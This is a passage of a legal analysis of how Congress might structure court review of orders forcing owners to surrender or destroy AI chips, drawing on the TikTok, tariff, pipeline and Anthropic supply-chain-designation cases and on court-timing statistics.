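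The Congressional Research Service's *Jurisdiction Stripping* (2018) concluded that the decision's meaning was uncertain. The pipeline's opponents, led by Appalachian Voices (2023), told the Supreme Court that Thomas's opinion was not binding and that section 324 was aimed at their litigation. They were right that the opinion, with the support of only four justices, lacked a majority. But section 324 was easier to defend than the Michigan law, because Congress also approved the permits, which changed the rule the courts would have applied.

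For chips, this dispute would arise only if Congress tried to end suits that owners had already filed. A clause passed with the power to issue orders would apply to future cases and would look much less like interference. If Congress did try to end pending suits, Ginsburg and Sotomayor's reasoning would help it less against owners than against Patchak. The government can withdraw its consent to an ordinary suit about an official's decision, but the right to compensation for a taking comes from the Constitution.

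### The permitting act of December 2026

Congress has recently applied some of these limits to projects of all kinds. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 with a 150-day deadline for some environmental suits, according to the conservative Western Journal's *Green New Deal Lovers Beware*. A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, overtook it, passing the Senate 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026 without committee hearings, according to Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026). The House agreed on 1 December, and President Trump signed the bill two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

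People who object to a project's NEPA review now have 150 days to sue instead of six years. Courts may not issue injunctions or cancel permits in those suits, according to a Bloomberg summary in Mint, *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*, which may leave out exceptions. Under the rule as summarized, a challenger could prove that a study was inadequate and the project could still go ahead. The September text also sent NEPA cases straight to the courts of appeals, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reported that lawyers cautioned this might not produce faster results.

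Unlike section 324, the act seems to leave pending suits under the old law. In *BAAJA would weaken the law that has stalled warehouse detention camps*, Wriston (2026) concludes the same about four suits over federal detention sites, based on the Senate's text. Congress therefore avoided most of the argument over *Klein*. For a chip programme, the act would weaken suits by neighbours of a new monitored facility, but not suits by the chips' owners.

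### When waiting means destruction

None of these cases involved a law that let officials destroy a person's own property before any judge had looked at the order. Nken, if deported, could in theory have come back. The challengers at Big Bend and along the Mountain Valley route faced permanent damage, but mostly to land and rivers that belonged to other people.

The government's closest precedent is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), one of the food cases Chief Justice Stone relied on in *Yakus*. Chicago's health officers wanted to destroy, without a hearing, 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The Supreme Court allowed it because the owner could sue them afterwards and win damages if the poultry had been sound. Destroying sealed chips is less urgent than destroying rotten meat, and the chips' owner might be unable to sue for damages afterwards if Congress shielded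 officials from them.

A judge who thought a ban on interim relief unfair would probably try to avoid striking it down. The judge could read it narrowly, as Roberts did in *Nken*, pause the destruction briefly while deciding whether the court had jurisdiction, or rule on the whole case before the date set for destruction. If the statute left no room for any of this, the owner would have a strong due-process claim. The main argument, drawn from *Scripps-Howard*, would be that a ruling that the order was unlawful would come after the chips were gone. The government could answer that compensation would be enough, but an owner whose cluster fell below the threshold might not be entitled to any.

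Judges would have less reason to resist a ban on injunctions that covered only moving and sealing chips. The government could also argue, as it did successfully about Big Bend, that Congress had already weighed the harm of going ahead against the harm of delay.

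## 2018 to 2026: one court for technology orders, and the TikTok and Anthropic cases

The border and pipeline laws mainly limited the claims people could bring. Two recent technology laws let challengers raise almost any claim, but only in the D.C. Circuit and only within a fixed time. TikTok litigated under one in 2024 and Anthropic under the other in 2026.

### TikTok: 255 days from petition to final ruling

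In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies in the United States would have to drop the app or risk penalties of up to $5,000 per user. President Biden signed the law on 24 April, so the ban was due to begin on 19 January 2025.

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to the TikTok law or to anything officials do under it. Challengers had 165 days from enactment, until 6 October 2024, to contest the law, and they have 90 days to contest an official's action, finding or determination. Because the clause covers challenges to the statute itself, it avoids the gap that let judges in Philadelphia hold up the railroad plan in 1974. Congress put no limit on interim relief. The deadline for challenging the law fell 105 days before the ban was due to take effect, which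 left judges some time to rule first.

TikTok and ByteDance petitioned on 7 May 2024, 13 days after the law was enacted, and a group of TikTok creators petitioned a week later. Both sides asked for a ruling by 6 December to leave time for Supreme Court review. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 September and ruled on 6 December, 213 days after the first petition. All three judges upheld the law, although Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan applied a more lenient First Amendment test than the other two.

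TikTok then asked the D.C. Circuit to block the law while it appealed. The judges refused on 13 December, noting that TikTok could cite no case in which a court had upheld an Act of Congress and then suspended it for a further appeal. The Supreme Court took the case on 18 December but put off the injunction request until after argument on 10 January. It upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, and no court had suspended the law before then.

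TikTok had done much better in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to ban the app by executive order. Users and the company sued in ordinary district courts. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions within weeks, and the government dropped them the following year. The single court was only part of the difference, because the judges in 2020 had found that the emergency-powers law behind the order probably didn't allow it, and Congress removed that objection in 2024 by passing its own ban.

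The ruling came two days before the ban began, but the government didn't enforce the ban. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. On 20 January President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the instruction several times during 2025. The Attorney General also wrote to companies such as Apple and Google, assuring them that they would not be liable. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. A new American joint venture took over the app in January 2026, about a year late.

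A chip programme would have the same weakness. A clause can stop owners from delaying an order in court, but it can't make a president carry out the order, and other members of a coalition would be watching to see whether he did.

### The tariff cases: when jurisdiction depends on the merits

Congress chose the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges to a single TikTok law, but it assigns customs disputes by category. Since 1980 the Court of International Trade, a trial court in New York, has had exclusive jurisdiction over suits against the United States that arise out of a law "providing for" tariffs. The Federal Circuit hears the appeals.

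In early 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. V.O.S. Selections, a New York wine importer, sued with four other small businesses in the trade court on 14 April. Learning Resources, an Illinois maker of educational toys, sued with a sister company in the federal district court in Washington on 22 April.

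Learning Resources argued that the 1977 Act didn't authorise tariffs at all. If so, it wasn't a law providing for tariffs, and the trade court didn't have exclusive jurisdiction over the case. But to accept that argument, a judge had to decide the main question in the lawsuit first. Judges in Florida and Montana sent similar suits to the trade court, and one in San Francisco dismissed California's suit, ruling that it belonged in the trade court. Judge Rudolph Contreras, in Washington, accepted the argument and kept Learning Resources' case.

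On 28 May the trade court struck down the tariffs and barred the government from collecting them. On 29 May Contreras granted an injunction to only the two toy companies and paused it so that the government could appeal. The Federal Circuit suspended the trade court's order that same day, and the tariffs stayed in force throughout the appeals. In August the full Federal Circuit ruled seven to four that the tariffs were unlawful.

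The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, 312 days after the wine importer sued. It also held that the toy companies had sued in the wrong court, and ordered their case dismissed even though it had accepted their main argument. The tariffs had changed the official tariff schedule, which counts as law providing for tariffs whether or not the President had the power to change it. The mistake did the toy companies little harm, because the ruling in the importer's case struck down the same tariffs. A chip owner fighting an order addressed to it alone would have no parallel case to rely on.

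If the clause sending chip cases to a single court covered "orders authorised by this Act", an owner could argue in any district court that the order against it was unauthorised and so fell outside the clause. Congress could prevent this by covering any order that officials issue in the name of the Act.

The tariff cases also show that a specialised court doesn't shorten the appeals. The trade court ruled in 44 days, but the government then collected tariffs for another 268 days. The Supreme Court did not explain how importers would get their money back.

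### The 2018 supply chain law

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets federal agencies exclude technology suppliers they consider security risks. Congress wrote it largely with foreign equipment makers in mind. In Title 41 of the U.S. Code, section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from procurement, and section 1327 covers judicial review.

A party has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit after officials notify it of an exclusion. Because the period starts with that notice, a supplier does not miss the deadline merely by failing to read the Federal Register. The petitioner may argue that the decision was arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, poorly supported by the evidence or made without the required procedures. Those are nearly all the arguments that the Administrative Procedure Act would allow.

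No court or administrative body may review an exclusion, or anything an agency does to implement one, except through that petition or under the separate statute on contract disputes. Congress didn't mention enforcement proceedings, but this limit probably works as an enforcement bar too, so a contractor that an agency punished for using a banned product would have trouble arguing that the ban was unlawful. The scheme expires on 31 December 2033 unless Congress renews it, so an agreement meant to last for decades would need a more durable arrangement.

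### Evidence the petitioner never sees

Section 1327 also lets the government win with secret evidence, and classified evidence alone can be enough to support its decision. Officials must file the record they relied on, and the petitioner gets the parts that are neither classified nor privileged. Only the judges see classified material, sensitive transport-security information, privileged police files, material from foreign-intelligence surveillance and anything else protected by law. They must keep this material sealed and return it to the government when the case ends.

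The government could want such a rule for chips. Its evidence that a company runs an undeclared cluster might come from an informant or an intercepted message. The company might be able to prove the informant wrong, but only if it knew what the informant had said.

Judges have been uneasy about secret evidence. The TikTok law had no rule on it, but the government gave the courts classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court based its ruling on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was glad of this because secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns.

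The closest precedent for a property owner is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a due-process right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property, but no right to see the classified evidence. Section 1327 gives a company the unclassified record once it is in court, which may be too late to satisfy *Ralls* if officials have already taken the chips.

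### One dispute under two statutes

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, to accept "all lawful uses" of its technology. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the department could carry out.

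On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal notices, one relying on section 4713 and the other on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law that lets Hegseth's department keep risky suppliers out of its national security systems.

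The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may do such things, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

Only the D.C. Circuit could hear the claim under the 2018 law. The 2010 law does not limit challenges to one court, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in a district court, along with the two announcements of 27 February. It filed both cases on 9 March, one in Washington and the other in San Francisco, its home city. In the Washington case, Anthropic (2026) called the department's actions a pretext for retaliation and said they violated the First and Fifth Amendments.

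| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under the 2010 law, and the announcements of 27 February | Designation under the 2018 law |
| Interim ruling | 26 March (day 17): injunction granted | 8 April (day 30): stay refused |
| Ruling on legality | 27 August (day 171): mostly for Anthropic | 25 September (day 200): for the department |
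| Next court | Ninth Circuit | Full D.C. Circuit or Supreme Court |

### The interim rulings

Judge Rita Lin's injunction in San Francisco blocked the President's and Hegseth's announcements as well as the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the department to keep buying Claude. Officials could still take any lawful step that had been available to them on 27 February, according to a passage quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

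Six days later three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they applied the four-part test from *Nken* but based their decision on the balance of harms. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win.

The judges thought Anthropic's losses were mostly financial. A hearing before the exclusion would have been useful to the company mainly for keeping its contracts, and the company had not shown that the government's actions were deterring it from speaking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that most customers would be unaffected, and there was some evidence that the publicity had helped sales. Even so, the judges accepted that the losses were irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover the money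 if it won.

The judges gave more weight to the harm a stay would do to the military, which would have had to go on dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The department depended on Anthropic for updates, relations had broken down, and the judges were reluctant to override the department's judgment on national security. They refused the stay but sped up the case, with a hearing on 19 May.

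A chip owner could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to a consolidation order. Because Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier, a stay would have forced the government to keep using its product, whereas a stay of a consolidation order would leave the owner's servers where they were. But the government could respond that unmonitored chips are dangerous in themselves. An owner able to claim compensation would also find it harder than Anthropic did to argue that its loss was irreparable.

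The order left two questions about the review clause open. One was whether section 1327 prevents the court from granting a stay, as the government had suggested. The section doesn't mention stays, which under *Scripps-Howard* would normally leave the power in place, but it does make the court's ruling on the petition the "exclusive judicial remedy". The judges did not need to decide the question because they refused the stay on other grounds.

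The judges also asked whether they had jurisdiction. Section 1327 covers petitions against a "covered procurement action", and it was unclear whether Hegseth's general determination was one or whether Anthropic had to wait until officials excluded it from a particular contract. Both sides had to brief whether the petition was premature, even though no other court could hear it. The court later decided the merits. A chip statute could avoid this question by stating that the order itself is reviewable from the day the owner receives it.

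The combined effect confused outsiders because one designation was blocked while the other was in force, for the same company and products. On the day of the refusal, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, still treated how the order fitted with Lin's injunction as an open question.

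### The final rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She called the government's record slim. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated after the two announcements, and it no longer argued that Anthropic could access its models once they were installed. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and had denied it the hearing the Fifth Amendment required. She also held that the 2010 law did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract terms, and did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

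She found some of the evidence hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, after the designation, an under secretary had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. She also ruled for the government on one separation-of-powers claim, and in favor of some agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

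The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review, the majority thought that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the 2010 law, but that the wording of the 2018 law did not require one. Katsas wrote, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that the department had reason to worry a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

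The majority also let the department cut all ties with Anthropic without reviewing each system that used Claude. It doubted that the designation had done much more damage than an ordinary cancellation would have, because Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. On the constitutional claims, it held that a chance to object after the exclusion was enough because the government needed to act fast. It saw no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and ended the relationship only when the company refused a contract term.

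Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covered only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that refused the Secretary's terms would risk being labelled a threat to national security.

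Within a month, two federal courts gave opposite answers to the same constitutional questions about the same events. They disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk because they were applying different statutes, and about retaliation because they interpreted the officials' motives differently. Although one of the statutes named a single court, this did not prevent the conflict because the government had used both.

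The win in California helped Anthropic's customers much less than it seemed to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once. If officials based an order on two statutes, a chip owner would face the same problem and might have to win in two courts to keep its servers.

### 180 days to remove, 200 days to rule

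On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. That period ended on 1 September, 24 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

If officials kept to the schedule, they removed Claude from the department's systems before the court decided whether they could exclude it. The evidence suggests that contractors, at least, ran late. After the ruling, the National Law Review was still advising contractors on how to answer requests to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's products, and it expected enforcement to speed up. Even if Anthropic had won, the department could have removed the designation and bought from another company, so Anthropic might never have regained the business.

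The case took 200 days even though the court had agreed to expedite it. The judges held the hearing on day 71 and asked for more briefs two days later, and both sides then wanted an extra week to write them. In early June Anthropic told the court that it had received the department's decision on reconsidering the designation. A second petition followed, apparently challenging that decision, and the court joined it to the first on 24 June. The last brief arrived on 3 August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the docket. Henderson had opposed the final round of briefs.

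TikTok's case took 213 days to reach the same stage, also on an accelerated schedule. Both figures are well above the draft chip agreement's 120 days. They may overstate the time a court needs, because the parties in TikTok's case worked backwards from a date that Congress set. The Supreme Court, with a ban weeks away, decided the case 30 days after accepting it.

### How much one dispute can show

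The comparison in the table is too weak to show that a single-court clause favours the government or saves no time. The San Francisco suit included a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which was harder to defend than a decision about what the military itself would use. Lin was also applying a narrower statute. One judge decided one case and a divided panel of three decided the other. With different judges, either court might have ruled the other way.

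The difference in speed was also small. The D.C. Circuit took 13 days longer than the San Francisco court to rule on interim relief and 29 days longer to reach a final ruling, and the second petition probably accounts for part of the delay. A single court should still save time over the whole dispute, because a party that loses in San Francisco can go to the Ninth Circuit and then the Supreme Court, while a party that loses in the D.C. Circuit has already used its one appeal as of right. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California after Lin's permanent injunction, so the time saved cannot be measured yet.

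Neither case involved taking anyone's property. Anthropic kept its models, computers and other customers, and the dispute was over who would supply the military. A judge considering an order to hand over a company's servers would have to weigh different harms.

### The request to the full court

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and reply that the 2018 law normally requires, and that the majority was wrong to treat this as harmless. A week later former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs in support of Anthropic. A think tank aligned with President Trump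 sided with the department in November.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, day 254, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). The Supreme Court issued its final ruling in TikTok's case on day 255.

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the judges agree, they would ordinarily set aside the September judgment and begin a new round of argument. The designation would stay in force in the meantime unless they also granted the stay that the panel refused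 in April.

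## Applying these clauses to an order to surrender or destroy chips

The military's deadline for removing Claude passed 24 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's exclusion. A chip owner could lose more from a late ruling, because officials can't return chips they have destroyed. Adding dates to a hypothetical statute shows when a ruling would arrive.

Suppose the Commerce Department delivers a chip consolidation order to a company on day 0. The company must surrender its chips to a monitored facility by day 180, and officials will destroy them on day 365. These dates are illustrative and do not appear in any bill. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow only 120 days for consolidation but would monitor the existing chips instead of destroying them.

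### The same order under three sets of rules

Suppose first that the statute doesn't mention courts. The company sues in a district court on day 30 and asks for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic won one in San Francisco in 17 days, and at that speed the chip company would have one on day 47. The chips would still be in its building on day 180, and might still be there on day 365.

A final ruling would take much longer. Most suits against agencies end before the pretrial stage, because the judge works from the agency's file and holds no trial. In the year to September 2025, civil cases in the Washington district court that ended before that stage, after some action by the judge, took a median of 8.8 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. At that pace the company would get its ruling around day 300. The loser would have 60 days to appeal. Appeals in civil and criminal cases took a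 median of 10.2 months nationally, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*, so the court of appeals would rule around day 670, ten months after the destruction date.

The government could ask a higher court to suspend the injunction while the case continued, as the Supreme Court did within 38 days in the Big Bend case. If the higher court agreed, or if the first judge refused an injunction, the company would surrender its chips on day 180 and get a ruling about two months before the destruction date.

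Now suppose that only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge, and that the company files on the last day of a 60-day deadline. If the court decides in 200 days, as it did for Anthropic, judgment comes on day 260. That is 80 days after surrender but 105 days before destruction, so a company that won would get working chips back.

Further review would soon use up the 105 days. When the government is a party, the loser has 45 days to ask for rehearing, which here means until day 305. If the loser asked on the last day and the court took 30 days to refuse, the 90 days for a certiorari petition would run until day 425. A company that skipped rehearing would have until day 350 to petition, and the government would then have 30 days to respond. The destruction date would therefore probably arrive before the justices had decided whether to take the case, unless the parties filed early or a court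 postponed the destruction. A company that won on day 260 would also have to wait, because a court of appeals judgment normally takes effect a week after the rehearing deadline, which here is day 312.

The assumption of 200 days is also optimistic. The D.C. Circuit took a median of 17.1 months to decide agency cases on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*, up from 16.6 months in the previous year's edition, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025). Of the twelve circuits in the tables, only the Second, which covers New York, was slower. At 17.1 months, the court would rule on a petition filed on day 60 around day 580, seven months after officials had destroyed the chips.

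The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit for a stay. The court took 30 days to deny Anthropic's request for a stay, so a decision might come around day 90. If the judges granted the stay, the company would keep its chips until day 260 or later, despite the single court and the short deadline.

Finally, suppose the statute also forbids every court to stay, enjoin or otherwise delay an order before final judgment. The company would then have to surrender its chips on day 180, however early it sued and however strong its case. Judges might still pause the order for a couple of weeks while they decided whether the ban on delays was valid, as happened with the Mountain Valley Pipeline. A ruling in 200 days could save the chips from destruction on day 365, but a ruling at the usual pace would come too late.

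| | Ordinary review | D.C. Circuit only, 60 days to file | The same, with no interim relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company sues | Day 30 here, but it has six years | Day 60 at the latest | Day 60 at the latest |
| Could a judge pause the surrender? | Yes, perhaps by day 47 | Yes, perhaps by day 90 | No |
| First ruling on legality, at the pace of Anthropic's two cases | Day 201 | Day 260 | Day 260 |
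| First ruling, at the median pace | About day 300 | About day 580 | About day 580 |
| Ruling on an appeal as of right | About day 670 | No such appeal | No such appeal |

### What each rule takes off the timetable

The filing deadline shortens only the time before the company sues. Without one, the company could wait until day 170 to ask for an emergency order, when its servers were ready to ship. Under a 60-day deadline, the judges would know about the dispute four months before the surrender date. A 30-day deadline would move the judgment from day 260 to day 230, a small gain given that more owners would miss it.

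Sending cases straight to a court of appeals removes the district court stage, which would save between two months and more than 16, depending on the statistics used. The low estimate adds the district court's median of 8.8 months to the 10.2 months for an appeal, giving 19 months, two more than the D.C. Circuit's median for agency cases. This estimate is probably too low, because the district court's median includes weak suits that judges dismissed early, whereas the D.C. Circuit's agency cases are often large disputes over national regulations. The high estimate compares the D.C. Circuit's median with the national median for cases that went through both levels, which was 33.6 months from the first filing to the appeal ruling. It is too high for a chip case because the national figure includes criminal prosecutions and full trials.

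A district judge, however, would normally issue a first ruling sooner than the single court would. An owner who expects to be denied an injunction might therefore prefer the district court, which could issue a judgment before day 365.

Sending challenges to a single court also takes away the owner's choice of judge. Owners lose little chance to pick a faster court, because the districts where they would probably sue handle civil cases at similar speeds. In the year to June 2026, the median civil case took 7.0 months in the Northern District of California, 7.4 in the Western District of Texas and 6.3 in the Eastern District of Virginia, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which despite its title covers every circuit outside Washington, D.C.

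Only the ban on interim relief guarantees the surrender date, and none of these rules makes judges decide faster. The court would have to expedite the case to do that. In the D.C. Circuit, the median times were 7.0 months to the last main brief, another 4.2 to argument and another 5.7 to a ruling, so about eleven of the seventeen months passed before the judges heard the case. Anthropic's expedited case reached argument in 71 days and TikTok's in 132. The judges then ruled on Anthropic's in 129 days, compared with the usual median of about 170. Expediting saves most of its time before argument, so a statute meant to produce a much faster ruling would also have to shorten the time judges take to write it.

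### Which court

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and advises Congress on changes, recommended in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) that challenges to regulations made after public comment ordinarily go straight to a court of appeals. By then the agency that issued the regulation has already compiled a record, somebody would probably appeal a district judge's decision anyway, and direct review gives challengers less room to shop for a court. The Conference noted that only a minority of statutes name a single court.

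That advice suits the regulation defining a covered cluster, but it fits individual orders less well, and the recommendation doesn't cover them. A court of appeals hears no witnesses, so if the department never asked the company whether its two buildings share a network, the file may contain no evidence on that point for the judges to review.

Congress could give the company a hearing first. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for binding private industry to a treaty, does this for civil fines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company accused of obstructing an inspection has 15 days from the notice to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If it loses and the agency lets the decision stand, it has 30 days to petition a court of appeals. If it doesn't ask for a hearing,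 the fine becomes final and the company can't appeal.

There might not be time to hold full hearings for hundreds of owners between day 0 and day 180. A quicker process would let an owner demand a recount within 15 days, and an inspector would visit the site and add a signed report to the file. For disputes that a count cannot settle, Congress could copy a provision of the Hobbs Act, the statute in the junk-fax cases. It lets a court of appeals send a case to a district court if the agency held no hearing and the parties genuinely disagree about the facts. Sending a case to a district court would add months, so it makes sense only while the chips are already in storage.

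Under the 1998 Act, a company can file these petitions in the D.C. Circuit or any circuit where it resides or does business, which for a national company could mean almost all of them. This choice does little harm when the dispute is about a fine for one blocked inspection. But chip owners would be arguing about the same definition of a cluster, and circuits could adopt different ones while inspectors from other countries tried to apply a single definition.

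The D.C. Circuit has more experience with national regulation than other circuits and has already handled both technology cases, but Congress might choose a faster court if speed were the only aim. The median time for agency cases was 8.5 months in the Fifth Circuit, 9.6 in the Third and 9.7 in the Sixth. Those courts hear different kinds of agency case, however, and a sudden load of chip petitions could slow any of them.

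Whichever court Congress picks, the statute should state that the court has jurisdiction as well as telling people to file there. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendation* (2021) found statutes that only tell people where to file, which can leave a court unsure whether it has power to hear the petition.

### One challenge to the rule, many to the orders

The department would publish a regulation defining a covered cluster and send an order to each owner. The owners would share many objections to the regulation, while objections to an order would mostly concern one building.

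The department could therefore publish the regulation early, for example 80 days before the first orders. Petitions would then be due 20 days before the orders, and a court that took 200 days would rule on day 180, as the first chips arrived at the facilities. The government would know whether its definition was lawful, and a company that lost the argument would have less reason to bring it again. If the court took the median time, the department would have to publish about 400 days before the first orders to get the same result, and few governments in a hurry would wait that long.

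The statute needs separate names for rules and orders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an "order" is any agency decision except a rule. Some statutes send challenges to "orders" to a court of appeals without mentioning rules, and the Conference warned Congress in its 2024 recommendation against using one word to cover both.

The D.C. Circuit often combines cases. In the year to September 2024, it closed 241 agency cases on the merits, 159 of them by combining them with another case. The following year, it did so in 72 of 158. Most of these were probably petitions by several parties against the same regulation, which are easy to combine. Two hundred petitions about different buildings would raise different facts, though the judges could decide a few test cases and put the rest on hold.

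Naming one court would also make late challenges to the regulation less disruptive. A panel of the D.C. Circuit must follow earlier panels' rulings. If the court upheld the definition in the first year, a visual-effects studio that received its order in the second year could raise the same objection and lose quickly, but the court would still hear a new argument. If twelve circuits could hear challenges, each late challenger could restart the dispute in a court that had never ruled on it, so the government would have more reason to insist on a strict deadline.

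### When the clock starts, and for whom

One common way of writing a deadline gives people one day less to file. If an order arrives on 1 March and the owner may petition "within 60 days after" it, the last day is 30 April. If the owner may petition "within the 60-day period beginning on" the date of the order, the period includes 1 March and ends on 29 April. The Administrative Conference of the United States found that people had lost their cases by filing one day late under the second wording, and it saw no policy reason for that result. It unanimously recommended that Congress use "within" or "not later than" a number of days after the event.

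The Conference also wanted Congress to say which event starts the period. Some statutes start it when an agency "issues" or "prescribes" a rule, and parties have gone to court over which day that was. For rules made after public comment, the Conference recommended the day of publication in the Federal Register. For a chip consolidation order, the better starting point is the day an official hands the order to the owner or delivers it to the site, as the examples of the contractors and the studio show.

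Delivering the order would often be simple. Under the draft agreement, governments would find chips partly through mandatory reporting, so they would have an address from the registration form. If an owner had not reported and officials found the chips through power use or a tip, they would deliver the order to the building where the servers were.

People other than the owner can also lose money when chips are surrendered or destroyed. A bank may have lent against the servers, and a customer may have paid for a year of computing time. If Congress wanted lenders to be able to challenge an order, the department could send them a copy, because lenders usually file public notices of their claims on a borrower's equipment. Customers are harder to find, so it would be simpler to let only the owner and lenders that have filed notices petition, and leave customers to seek any compensation through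 their contracts.

Congress should also say whether a court may excuse a late filing. If the statute is silent, a court would probably presume that it may, given the recent tolling cases. A sentence giving an owner 30 more days if it can show that it never received the order would settle the most common case and avoid a dispute. The Conference would also let courts accept a petition with the wrong title. Most courts already do, but a few people have lost their right to review because they called the document by another name.

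### Which claims go there, and who pays

To avoid the disputes described earlier, the single court's jurisdiction should cover every rule or order that officials claim to issue under the statute, any failure to issue one, and any challenge to the statute itself. Claims for compensation would stay in the Court of Federal Claims, as they do under the 1998 Act.

An owner whose cluster was below the limit might win its petition and still get no compensation for destroyed chips, because the seizure was unauthorised. Section 103 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) treats anything done "pursuant to or under the color of" the Act as government action for a public purpose. If a chip statute used the same words, an owner could probably claim compensation even when officials had miscounted the chips, since they would have been acting under the statute's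 apparent authority.

Other parts of section 103 would fit chips badly. Its drafters worried that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, and the rules on proof concern only secret information. A claimant must also give a year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, so that the government can seek redress through diplomacy. The year doesn't count towards the time limit for suing, but a small company that had just lost its servers would have to survive that year without payment. Claims of up to $10,000 can go to a district court instead, but a single H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025.

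Section 102 is more useful because it bars officials from requiring anyone, in connection with the treaty, to give up a constitutional right as a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit. Without a rule like that, the Commerce Department could offer generous remote access to owners who dropped their petitions, and a company that depended on its chips might find the offer hard to refuse.

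### Surrender on time, destruction after judgment

The timetable works best for both sides if Congress treats surrender and destruction differently. It could bar all courts from delaying surrender and bar the department from destroying any chip until the owner's case is over. On day 180 the chips would be in a sealed, monitored room, where they could not train a model. The owner would have lost the use of them but could still get them back.

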